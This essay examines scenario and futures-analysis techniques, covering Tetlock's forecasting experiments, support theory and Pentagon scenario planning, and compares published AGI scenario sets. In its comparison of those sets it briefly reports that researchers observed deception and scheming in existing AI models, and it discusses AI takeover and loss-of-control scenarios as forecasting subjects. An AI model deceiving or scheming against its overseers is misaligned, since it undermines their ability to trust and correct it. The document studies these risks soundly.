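The results on ACH apply only partly to the four futures techniques. An analyst using ACH ranks a list of hypotheses, usually about something that has already happened, whereas the main task in alternative futures analysis or a cone of plausibility is to create the list of possible futures. ACH's failure to help people choose the right tribe is therefore weak evidence about whether a matrix would help them imagine a future they had overlooked.

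The findings about how people follow instructions transfer more readily. If most analysts depart from a central rule of ACH just after learning it, others may well skip steps in a scenario exercise. Noise is also likely to be a problem, because different groups of analysts can choose different drivers, endpoints and assumptions. The objection about opposite biases applies particularly to what-if analysis, since a technique that stops analysts from dismissing an unlikely event could make them take it too seriously. Tetlock's experiments are more directly relevant to this than the research on ACH, because they tested scenario writing and found that it made people's predictions less accurate.

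Agencies could test the futures techniques directly by randomly assigning some teams to use alternative futures analysis and others to discuss the same question freely for the same number of hours. Two years later, judges who didn't know which teams had used the technique could check how many of the important developments each team had considered. Every team should also give probabilities for a fixed list of events, because otherwise the team that listed the most possibilities would probably score best.

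## Does imagining a future improve judgment or make that future seem likelier?

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, spent about 20 years collecting forecasts from political experts. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* includes two experiments testing a claim that consultants were making to business clients, that imagining a wider range of futures and the drivers behind each one could cure overconfidence. When Tetlock had his experts try it, their probabilities no longer added up to 100 percent and their predictions got worse.

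### Canada at 158 percent

One experiment was about whether Canada would break apart, and the other was about the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, participants gave the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to about 100 percent, as they should. They then imagined increasingly specific ways events could unfold. For example, Quebec might secede and the rest of the country might split, with Alberta moving closer to the United States. Afterwards, participants thought every outcome was more likely. The average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent, the economist Bryan Caplan reported for Econlib (2006).

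As an invented example, suppose an expert puts the chance that Canada stays together at 80 percent and the chance that it breaks up at 20 percent, then raises these estimates to 90 and 68 percent after the exercise. If a bet that pays $1 were priced at 90 cents for the first outcome and 68 cents for the second, anyone who bought both would pay $1.58 and be certain to get back only $1.

According to Steve LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, imagining a scenario raised its perceived likelihood more for specialists than for "dilettantes", Tetlock's word for well-informed professionals working outside their field. Tetlock also placed people on a scale from hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory, to foxes, who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. The effect was larger for foxes than for hedgehogs, and larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which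 things stayed the same. Foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of Tetlock's research, so the exercise most impaired the judgment of people an agency would particularly want to consult.

Tetlock and Lebow (2001) found in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* that experts with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way, which likely explains the difference. A hedgehog who is sure that Canada cannot break up probably dismisses the story before it can affect his estimate, which helps him only if his theory is right.

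When Tetlock's participants learned that their numbers were illogical, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had reached during the exercise. Like the foxes, the expert in the example above would divide both figures by 1.58, which gives 57 percent for a united Canada and 43 percent for a break-up. These add up to 100 percent, but the chance of a break-up is still more than double the original 20 percent.

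The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on totals, since a total of 158 percent is wrong whatever happens. Participants raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, but two countries are too few to show that scenarios usually make forecasts worse, and LeCompte calls the evidence limited. Canada also came close to a very different outcome in 1995, when Quebec's voters rejected independence by about one percentage point. If American Army planners had imagined the end of the Soviet Union in detail in 1988, the same exercise might have improved their forecasts.

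Tetlock did find one benefit. Experts tend to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were, but working through how things had looked at the time partly corrected their memories. An agency could use this exercise when it reviews an analytic line that failed.

### Why details raise estimates

Two psychologists had already proposed an explanation for totals like these. Tversky and Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. A description brings some amount of evidence to mind, which they call its support. If A and B are the only possibilities, the judged probability of A is

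P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support for each description. "Death due to an accident" covers drowning and electrocution, but few people think of those unless someone mentions them. Replacing a general description with a list of its parts is called unpacking, and it usually increases support.

Tversky and Koehler asked students how likely it was that a random death in the United States had a natural cause. The average answer was 58 percent. The estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73 percent, although these three categories cover exactly the same deaths. Splitting unnatural causes into categories also raised that estimate, from 32 to 53 percent. More than 90 percent of deaths were actually natural, so splitting the categories made the first estimate more accurate and the second less accurate. So when a scenario raises an estimate, the new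 estimate may be better or worse than the old one.

The practice question can show how much a probability estimate depends on which side the analysts unpack. Suppose they want to know whether nobody will control the most capable AI systems in December 2031. They can unpack "nobody" into cases such as thieves spreading copies or a developer losing control of its own system. They can also unpack "somebody" into companies, governments and combinations of the two. All the support values are invented.

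| What the analysts unpack | Support for "nobody" | Support for "somebody" | Judged chance of "nobody" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Only "nobody" | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| Only "somebody" | 1 | 13 | 7% |
| Both | 2 | 13 | 13% |

The estimate ranges from 7 to 18 percent without any new evidence. In a what-if analysis, analysts describe the unlikely event in detail and leave the expected future as a one-line judgment, as in the second row. In alternative futures analysis, they unpack all four worlds, which is fairer, but any future without a cell in the matrix gets no extra support.

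Support theory also explains how the probabilities given to alternative futures can add up to more than 100 percent. Suppose a group has just written a detailed story about one of four worlds and lumps the other three together as "something else". That world has a support of 4, and the other three have a combined support of 6, so the group gives it a chance of 4 out of 10, or 40 percent. If the group does this for each world in turn, the total is 160 percent, close to what Tetlock found. If it instead compares all four detailed stories at once, each has a support of 4 out of 16, so each gets 25 percent and the total is 100. Analysts who want probabilities should therefore estimate all the worlds together after writing the last story.

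### A story with five steps

A detailed scenario can also seem likelier than a vague one even though every added detail makes it less probable. Here is a version of the "Two superpowers" story, in which each step has an invented 80 percent chance if the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|
| An AI-assisted attack shuts down part of a power grid | 80% |
| Congress gives the president emergency powers over AI | 64% |
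| The American government takes charge of the leading laboratories | 51% |
| China's government does the same | 41% |
| Both governments are still in charge in December 2031 | 33% |

Each of the five steps has an 80 percent chance, but the chance of the whole story is only about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Adding that the attack comes in 2029 would make the story easier to picture, but if that detail has a 50 percent chance, it would halve the probability to about 16 percent.

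In *Everybody's an Expert*, his New Yorker review of Tetlock's book, Menand notes that experts also tend to find scenarios with more variables more likely. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Yet the second group's average estimate was 0.47 percent, compared with 0.14 percent for the first group. The invasion scenario gave people a reason for a suspension that they hadn't thought of themselves.

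In *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, Goodwin and Wright suggest that when people estimate the chance that a series of steps will all succeed, they stay too close to the probability of a single step. In their example, a machine with 100 parts, each with a 90 percent chance of working, sounds fairly dependable, but if the parts fail independently, the chance that all of them work is about 1 in 38,000. Goodwin and Wright also cite courtroom research in which judges asked whether the prosecution's account gave a natural explanation of what the accused had done, instead of weighing the probability of guilt. A scenario can persuade a policymaker in the same way.

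Writing a probability beside every step and multiplying them is an easy correction, but it can also mislead. An analyst who divides a disaster into 20 steps and gives each an 80 percent chance gets a total of about 1 percent, and almost any event will look impossible if divided finely enough. Later steps should often get much higher probabilities than they would in isolation, because the estimate assumes the earlier steps have already happened. For instance, a government that has already taken over the leading laboratories is very likely to take over the next one.

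### Experiments on imagining and explaining

Psychologists had found by the late 1970s that people who explain how a hypothetical event might happen come to think it more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) tested whether imagining the event is enough. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he had 97 undergraduates imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave Carter a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, students who imagined a good season for a university football team were more likely to predict that it would be invited to a major bowl game, but the effect didn't appear in several other predictions about the team.

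Carroll explained this with the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Gregory and colleagues found similar effects in 1982 when people imagined winning a contest or being arrested. They also had some homeowners imagine themselves enjoying cable television and told others only about its advantages. About 47 percent of the first group later subscribed, compared with 20 percent of the second. Imagining a future can therefore affect what people spend money on, which matters if policymakers take part in a scenario workshop.

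Imagining something can also make it seem less likely. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about vague ones, such as a malfunctioning nervous system. Students who tried to imagine the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them. Trying to imagine the vague symptoms had the opposite effect. An analyst who tries to picture an AI takeover and cannot work out the details might therefore conclude that it is improbable just because it is hard to picture.

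In 1995, Edward Hirt and Keith Markman showed that when people explained why a particular result might occur, the explanation influenced their predictions much less if they then explained a different result. The second result didn't have to be the opposite of the first, but it did have to be plausible. This favours considering several futures over a single what-if story, provided that people find the alternatives plausible.

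### Explaining an event as if it had happened

What-if analysts assume an event has happened and reason backward from it. Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington studied this kind of thinking in 1989 and called it prospective hindsight. They varied whether people explained a past or a future event, and whether the event was certain or only possible. People who treated an event as certain gave longer explanations with more concrete incidents. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference.

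The result supports telling analysts to assume that the event has happened, since an analyst who asks only whether it might happen will probably stop looking for reasons sooner. Mitchell and her colleagues measured how many reasons people gave and what kind they were, but not whether the reasons turned out to be right. Management writers often misreport the result as a 30 percent improvement in people's ability to identify the *correct* reasons for future outcomes.

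A related technique is the premortem, in which a team assumes that its plan has failed and explains why. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins compared it with other ways of criticising a plan for a flu epidemic, and found that it reduced people's confidence in the plan the most. This helps an overconfident team, but the premortem would probably have reduced confidence in a good plan as well.

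These studies suggest that what-if analysis is better for finding causes than for judging likelihood. The CIA's version fits this evidence well because it leaves out a probability estimate, though analysts can still form one privately while they write.

### Does scenario planning help managers?

Research on business planning has been more favourable to scenarios than Tetlock's experiments were. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with several scenarios. He thought planners could exploit the conjunction problem. If people find detailed stories too believable, a few such stories about neglected futures may offset their overconfidence in the future they expect.

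That defence works only if the two errors are about the same size. Wider ranges would also worsen the calibration of forecasters who are already underconfident, like the Canadian intelligence analysts.

Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found in 2013 that students who had used scenario planning were also less susceptible to the framing effect, in which people often choose differently when someone describes the same options as gains instead of losses. Scenario planning could help policymakers in the same way, since "the companies keep control" and "the government never gains control" may describe the same future.

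In 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues published field experiments with experienced transport planners. Working with several scenarios didn't reliably make the planners less confident. Their opinion of an investment rose or fell with how well it did in the scenario they had just considered. After several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible investments, which is often sensible when the future is uncertain. If one scenario can change an expert's opinion of an investment, whoever picks the scenarios has a lot of influence over the decision.

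Schoemaker and Meissner and Wulf found benefits, Phadnis's team found mixed effects, and Tetlock found harm. These results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. A manager can give wider ranges and choose more flexible projects while becoming worse at judging which future is likely.

Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study in which some forecasters learned a scenario method and others learned to reason about probability. The training took less than an hour a year. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes it as a rare case in which teaching people to overcome their biases improved their decisions. The scenario course covered drivers and best and worst cases, but it also taught people that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100 percent. That rule addresses the mistake Tetlock's experts had made about Canada,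 so the training's success isn't evidence that writing stories helps without the rule.

### "Not a predictive tool"

Heuer and Pherson reject Tetlock's experiments as a fair test. According to Artner and colleagues, they argue that intelligence agencies use scenarios to outline several futures that policymakers may encounter, not to predict which one will happen. Goodwin and Wright agree that a scenario is not a forecast. They point out that any single detailed scenario has an infinitesimal chance of coming true, and that a set of scenarios is meant to show the range of uncertainty.

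This reply is reasonable as far as accuracy scores are concerned. A hospital can rehearse for a power cut without knowing how likely one is, and the rehearsal isn't a failure if the power stays on. Rehearsing is worthwhile because it is inexpensive and power cuts are common enough to justify it.

Somebody has to judge likelihood before approving an expensive measure, even if the scenario paper gives no estimate. In the earlier example of one company dominating AI, a programme costing 2 billion dollars was worth the money if the event had more than a 2 percent chance. Suppose an official thinks the chance is 1 percent, reads a vivid story, and then feels it is closer to 5 percent. The official will now support the programme, although the story contained no evidence. The story could also skew the judgment of the analysts who wrote it. American rules require them to express likelihood in their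 other papers, and they can't easily forget the story when choosing between "unlikely" and "likely".

The reply also depends on scenarios preparing people, and there is little evidence that they do. Goodwin and Wright reviewed the research and found only one study of whether scenario planning improves companies' performance. That study had usable answers from 22 water companies and 25 information technology consultancies, which Goodwin and Wright considered too few for even indicative conclusions.

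They also ran a scenario exercise with the directors of a large European bank's mortgage business, only months before the American subprime crisis spread to the British housing market. The directors chose two main uncertainties, which were what would happen to borrowers paying only the interest on their mortgages and how healthy the mortgage-broker business would be. They recognised nothing that could lead to the crisis, and the bank was considering lending more to subprime borrowers. The exercise failed by Heuer and Pherson's standard, because it didn't prepare the directors for what happened.

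Goodwin and Wright think groups need dissenting outsiders, whom scenario planners call "remarkable people". They admit nobody knows whether such a person would have put the subprime crisis on the bank's agenda. Mixing perspectives has some laboratory support. The psychologist Ilan Yaniv prepared some people to see a decision one way and others to see it another way. Groups that mixed the two were less susceptible to framing than groups whose members all started with the same perspective. For the practice question, a group of AI company employees would probably benefit from including a trade unionist or a Chinese diplomat.

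In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) propose that organisations keep using scenarios but combine them with probability judgments. Tetlock's experiments suggest that an agency doing this should have people other than the scenario writers estimate the odds too, and should collect some estimates before anyone has read the scenarios.

### What AI scenarios do to forecasts

It isn't clear how far these effects apply to AI. RAND's eight worlds, the Ottawa scenarios and the Centre for Future Generations' ten endings all came without probabilities, so they don't show whether anyone's forecasts changed.

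The closest evidence comes from debates about AI risk. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent several weeks reading and arguing together. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

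These people hardly changed their estimates, whereas Tetlock's experts on Canada changed theirs a lot. One possible reason is that the experts on Canada developed the stories themselves, while the people in the AI project heard arguments from opponents. Another is that people who have argued about AI risk for years behave like hedgehogs on this subject, even if they are foxes on others. If so, scenarios may most affect knowledgeable officials and analysts who haven't yet taken a side.

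Researchers could test this with existing scenarios. Half of the participants would read RAND's full story of "The AGI Coup", and the other half would read one sentence in which AI systems take control from people. Both groups would estimate the chance of that outcome before and after reading. The story never explains how the takeover happens, so its extra detail gives readers no reason to think a takeover is more likely. If they still raised their estimates more than the other group did, they would be responding to detail that isn't evidence.

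## Do the techniques only formalize what analysts already assume?

A vivid story can change people's estimates without giving them any evidence. A different complaint about the futures techniques is that analysts put their assumptions in at the start and get the same assumptions back at the end, in a tidier form. The argument has three premises:

1. Analysts use their own judgment to choose the drivers, the endpoints of each driver and the limits of what counts as plausible.
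2. No step in the procedure checks those choices against outside evidence.
3. The scenarios follow from those choices.

If all this is true, the scenarios only restate what the analysts already believed.

It is mostly right that a scenario exercise produces no new evidence about the future, and few defenders would deny it. But it doesn't follow that analysts learn nothing from the exercise. People learn from mathematical proofs, even though a proof adds nothing to its axioms, because nobody can see all the consequences of the axioms at once.

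### Does anything check the analysts' choices?

Analysts choose drivers by judgment. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) acknowledges that its own selection could be only so objective because people differ about what is plausible. In one of the CIA papers that Artner and colleagues reviewed, the analysts wrote that two drivers would be decisive but didn't explain why they had picked them.

Analysts do sometimes check these choices, though. Another CIA paper in the same review identifies four assumptions under a widely held judgment and sets out the evidence for and against each. It also examines whether any of the four was once true but no longer is, and what would follow if one were wrong. In a third paper, analysts studied 29 historical cases to see what had helped earlier negotiations succeed, so they didn't rely on intuition alone.

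These checks are optional, and many analysts do only some of them. Many of the National Intelligence Council papers in the review listed their key assumptions at the beginning but offered no alternative hypotheses. Listing an assumption makes it visible but doesn't test it. Indicators do test assumptions, but only once events start to unfold, and only if someone writes the indicators down.

Outside experts can provide a check earlier. RAND's interviewees changed the structure of its scenarios, and CFG's reviewers persuaded it to add an ending. But the experts' independence depends on how analysts choose and question them. Pavel and colleagues looked for prominent commentators on AI and geopolitics, who probably already thought that AGI would matter a great deal. Their script had interviewers describe the draft outcomes and ask which was most likely and which was preferable before asking what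 other scenarios policymakers should consider. That order risked anchoring the experts on the drafts. Asking for their own scenarios first would have tested the drafts better.

### Can analysts surprise themselves?

Scenarios follow logically from the analysts' choices, but someone can believe that each of six drivers might go either way without having thought about all 64 resulting futures. In the practice question, a group might accept that computing power could spread, that thieves could copy the models and that operators could lose the ability to stop the models, yet never picture all three happening together. The group would learn something from a method that showed it that future, even though it had already accepted each part. Neither the two-axis matrix nor the cone included that future, so this defence works better for methods that cover more combinations.

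Some published conclusions do little more than repeat the starting assumptions. For the AI Stall scenario in Ottawa, the organisers specified that AI would hardly improve and that many more people would use it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report as a central insight that adoption would drive change in this world more than breakthroughs would, but the scenario allowed almost no other answer. Pavel and colleagues similarly conclude that investing in American leadership is a foundational strategy across several favourable scenarios, but they had assumed that the United States leads in both of the scenarios where AGI strengthens it.

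Cass-Beggs and da Mota also suggest that even citizens of established democracies might be safer if an international body controlled the most powerful AI. A national leader who controlled both a superintelligence and the army could overcome domestic opposition, whereas rival military powers sharing control could threaten one another with retaliation. A reader might well not have reached this conclusion before considering the scenario.

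The authors may have already favored international control. Cass-Beggs co-wrote a proposal for a global convention on AI in 2024, before the workshop, and he and da Mota published a paper on a joint international AI laboratory in 2025. Their conclusion could still be right, but readers can't tell from the final report whether the scenarios led them to it or gave them another way to argue for it.

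Even if the techniques only formalize what analysts already assume, they put those assumptions in writing, where other people can correct them. For example, the list of drivers in CFG's account of its method defines a "narrow" American lead over China as less than one year, but the explanation of why CFG discarded certain combinations defines it as at least one year. Any reader can spot the contradiction, choose one definition and apply the rule for discarding combinations again. Readers couldn't find the same mistake if an expert made it in her head and published only a forecast.

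### How the Pentagon's starting points became end points

Writing assumptions down helps only if somebody questions them, and an institution may have reasons not to. *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon* (Michael Fitzsimmons, U.S. Army War College, 2019) describes such a case. Fitzsimmons had worked on the Pentagon's scenarios as a staff member and consultant, and he interviewed more than a dozen current and former officials, so this is an informed insider's account rather than a controlled study.

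Before 2002, each armed service generally used its own scenarios, and planners relied heavily on two hypothetical wars, one against Iraq and one against North Korea. The Pentagon then created a joint process to produce a wider range of scenarios with alternative assumptions. Officials from different parts of the department had to agree on them.

Officials argued about which scenarios were likely or plausible enough to plan for. Fitzsimmons calls the answers "entirely subjective and unverifiable". Officials could dispute whether the United States would really send combat forces to a particular continent, or how much of a commercial airport's parking space an ally would provide. The services had a stake in the answers because the scenarios helped determine which forces and weapons the Pentagon would buy.

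Because officials could rarely prove each other wrong, they often compromised. If they disagreed about whether the Army or the Marines should carry out a mission, they could split it between the two. They also tended to stay close to existing military doctrine, which made it hard to include new ideas such as drone swarms.

The first scenarios included variables with alternative settings, so analysts could see what happened when an assumption changed. Officials dropped this feature in 2005, partly because analysts hadn't been using it. Some participants thought this amounted to giving up, since the process was supposed to deal with uncertainty in large part by varying the assumptions.

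The managers of the process told critics that the scenarios were only starting points for analysis. According to Fitzsimmons, staff too often got no further, because they put so much effort into producing scenarios that they had little left for analysing them. By 2011, many people in the department believed the services were using complicated scenario analysis to justify what they already wanted. This concern was one reason the Pentagon's cost assessment office decided to withdraw from much of the work.

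This history supports the complaint, although the assumptions belonged more to institutions than to individual analysts. It also shows that formal scenarios don't always carry much authority. In 2011, when the Pentagon's leaders had to decide which missions and forces they could still afford after budget cuts, they relied mostly on current operations and existing war plans, even though the scenarios were meant for this sort of decision.

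Fitzsimmons still considers the shared scenarios and data a success, because they gave the services a common baseline to argue about. He recommends keeping them for detailed decisions about weapons and programmes. For broad strategy, he would let analysts change the assumptions without seeking every office's approval. The same rule would suit AGI scenarios, since ministries and companies could have as much to gain from a particular picture of AI as a service has from a particular picture of war.

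### Three sets of AGI scenarios side by side

If analysts' assumptions determine the scenarios, groups with different assumptions should produce different scenarios. The three main sets of scenarios on advanced AI allow a rough comparison.

| | RAND | Canadian workshop | CFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Number of developers; the other axis is the geopolitical outcome | Capability, controllability, number of leading developers | Nine on–off switches, including automated research, alignment and the American lead |
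| Definition of AGI | AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can | AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all relevant cognitive abilities | No AGI switch; the nearest is AI that makes AI research at least three times as fast |
| Main actors | American and Chinese governments, companies, nonstate groups, AGI itself | Leading companies and governments, mainly American and Chinese; superintelligence itself | American and Chinese developers and governments, Europe, AI systems |
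| Time horizon | None stated | 2030 | 2032 |
| Outside participants | 26 interviewees, mostly AI experts | About 30 officials, researchers and company representatives | 20 reviewers, none directly from industry |

All three groups treated the number of leading developers and the rivalry between the United States and China as central. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, like CFG, also assumed that losing control of AI is mainly a problem with very capable systems. The Canadian organisers chose controllable versions of the two scenarios without AGI, partly because weaker systems seemed easier to control. CFG considered unsolved alignment less important where AI had not automated research.

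The Canadian authors' own evidence makes that assumption questionable. They note that researchers had already observed deception and scheming in existing models, and they describe chatbots as much less reliable than simpler AI tools. Precarious Precipice includes some risk of losing control of AI agents, but neither group built a scenario in which operators repeatedly fail to control systems short of AGI. An agency could easily add such a scenario.

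The omissions also reflect who the scenarios were for. Pavel and colleagues organised their outcomes around whether the United States gains or loses. They considered another outcome, in which the United States and its rivals both gain power over everyone else, but covered it only as part of other scenarios. That outcome might matter most to a Canadian or Brazilian official.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota list many variables they mostly left out, such as robotics, public attitudes, the balance between cyberattack and defence, and the relative power of governments and companies. They invite readers to change these and make new scenarios. CFG considered a public backlash, a global economic crisis and the theft of models, but did not make any of them a separate variable because it thought they mattered mainly through their effects on other drivers. It also assumed that the computing power behind the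 largest training run would at first grow by at least 2.5 times a year, even in the Plateau scenario. Growth slows later, but no scenario begins with a collapse in the supply of chips or money.

### What 2026 has done to the assumptions

The slow scenarios have aged worst. One table in the Canadian report defines a stall as AI in 2030 being similar to AI in 2025. The full description uses 2026 as the baseline, presumably because AI had improved since the workshop. That change was sensible, but the AI Stall scenario was supposed to set the lower limit of what could happen. AI has already passed the original limit and would have to get worse to return to it.

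In CFG's Plateau scenario, even the best AI agents have limited ability to do long research tasks. This fits poorly with METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The estimate doesn't rule out Plateau, since the scenario's real stall doesn't come until 2028.

Recent events are also some evidence against scenarios with one dominant developer. RAND's "The New '90s" requires an American lead of more than a year, but by one estimate the best Chinese models of 2026 were only about four months behind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also had models with fairly similar scores that autumn. Either gap could still widen, and a company could be hiding a much larger lead.

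All three groups deliberately focused more on dramatic futures than on ordinary ones, and, on the pace of progress, that choice looks better now than it did in 2025. The assumption behind it may be correct even if the techniques did nothing to test it.

### Agreement between people who know one another

The three groups may have chosen similar drivers because the evidence supported them, or because they consulted many of the same people. Cass-Beggs and da Mota reviewed CFG's scenarios and cite them in their own work. Jeff Alstott of RAND also reviewed the scenarios, and Pavel and colleagues thank him as one of the managers who supported their report.

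All three groups also refer to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. CFG used the scenario's projections of computing power as an upper limit, and two of the scenario's authors were among CFG's reviewers. CFG's researchers met regularly with other AI scenario writers to criticise one another's drafts.

Criticism from informed people probably improved the scenarios, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence. If *n* equally reliable estimates have errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them is as useful as averaging this many independent estimates:

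effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With three estimates and an invented correlation of 0.8, the result is 3/2.6, or about 1.15. Two more estimates from the same circle would raise it only to about 1.19. One estimate from people who had never read the others could add much more.

How much this matters depends on the claim. It is easy to check that American and Chinese developers make the leading models, so agreement about the main rivals doesn't depend on a shared circle of experts. Agreement that AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence would be weak evidence, because nobody can check that yet. The authors know one another's work but still treated this question differently. Cass-Beggs and da Mota skipped the AGI stage, while Pavel and colleagues mostly describe worlds in which AGI lasts long enough to reshape international politics.

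### Experiments that could separate evidence from assumption

Conclusions should depend partly on prior beliefs, and a good test has to allow for this. Suppose two teams consider whether governments will take control of the leading AI systems. One starts at 20 percent and the other at 80 percent. Both then receive evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor, which should multiply their odds by four. The first team should move to 50 percent and the second to about 94 percent, leaving them 44 points apart even though both responded correctly.

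Researchers should therefore measure how far each team's probabilities move, as well as whether the teams end up agreeing. They could use an invented case, as in the experiment with the four tribes, so that they know how strong the evidence is. Some teams would use a futures technique, others would only discuss the case, and all would record probabilities before and after. Suppose the evidence should multiply the odds by 4. If the technique teams multiplied their odds by 3 and the discussion teams by only 1.5, the technique would have made people more responsive to evidence. If both groups multiplied their odds by only 1.5, the technique would have added nothing in this respect.

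Tetlock's experiments seem to be the closest anyone has come to testing whether the techniques only formalize what analysts already assume. In his Canada experiment, the scenario exercise changed the experts' estimates a great deal, which counts against the complaint that scenarios only return what people already believed. But the exercise changed the estimates without new evidence and made them incoherent.

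Another experiment would be to give independent teams the same question and compare the drivers they choose. The overlap between their lists would give a rough idea of how many drivers everyone had missed. Suppose one team lists 12 important drivers and another lists 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's drivers. If it also found about half of all the important drivers, then its 10 drivers imply a total of about 20. Together the teams named 16, so about four are missing.

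The calculation works only if the teams are independent. If both had read the same AI scenarios and had 9 drivers in common, the estimated total would fall to about 13, the number they had named between them. The list would then look complete just because they had read the same things. Even for independent teams, the estimate is too low because some drivers are easier to think of than others. The overlap between the three published AGI sets is therefore no reason to think that they include everything important.

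Researchers could also repeat the exercise with many different pairs of drivers as the axes to see which conclusions hold. In the practice question, changing the axes made an inspection law for AI look quite different. Nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment of this kind, or one with independent teams, for any of the four futures techniques, though Artner and colleagues called in 2016 for controlled experiments under conditions like those in intelligence agencies.

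RAND's conclusion that centralization is perhaps the most crucial factor would be a good one to test. Researchers could randomly assign half the teams to a matrix with the number of developers as an axis, and the other half to one that uses controllability and the speed of progress. Every team would then rank the same list of factors by importance. If centralization came first in both groups, the conclusion wouldn't depend on the choice of axes, but if only the teams that had it as an axis ranked it first, the matrix would probably be the reason.
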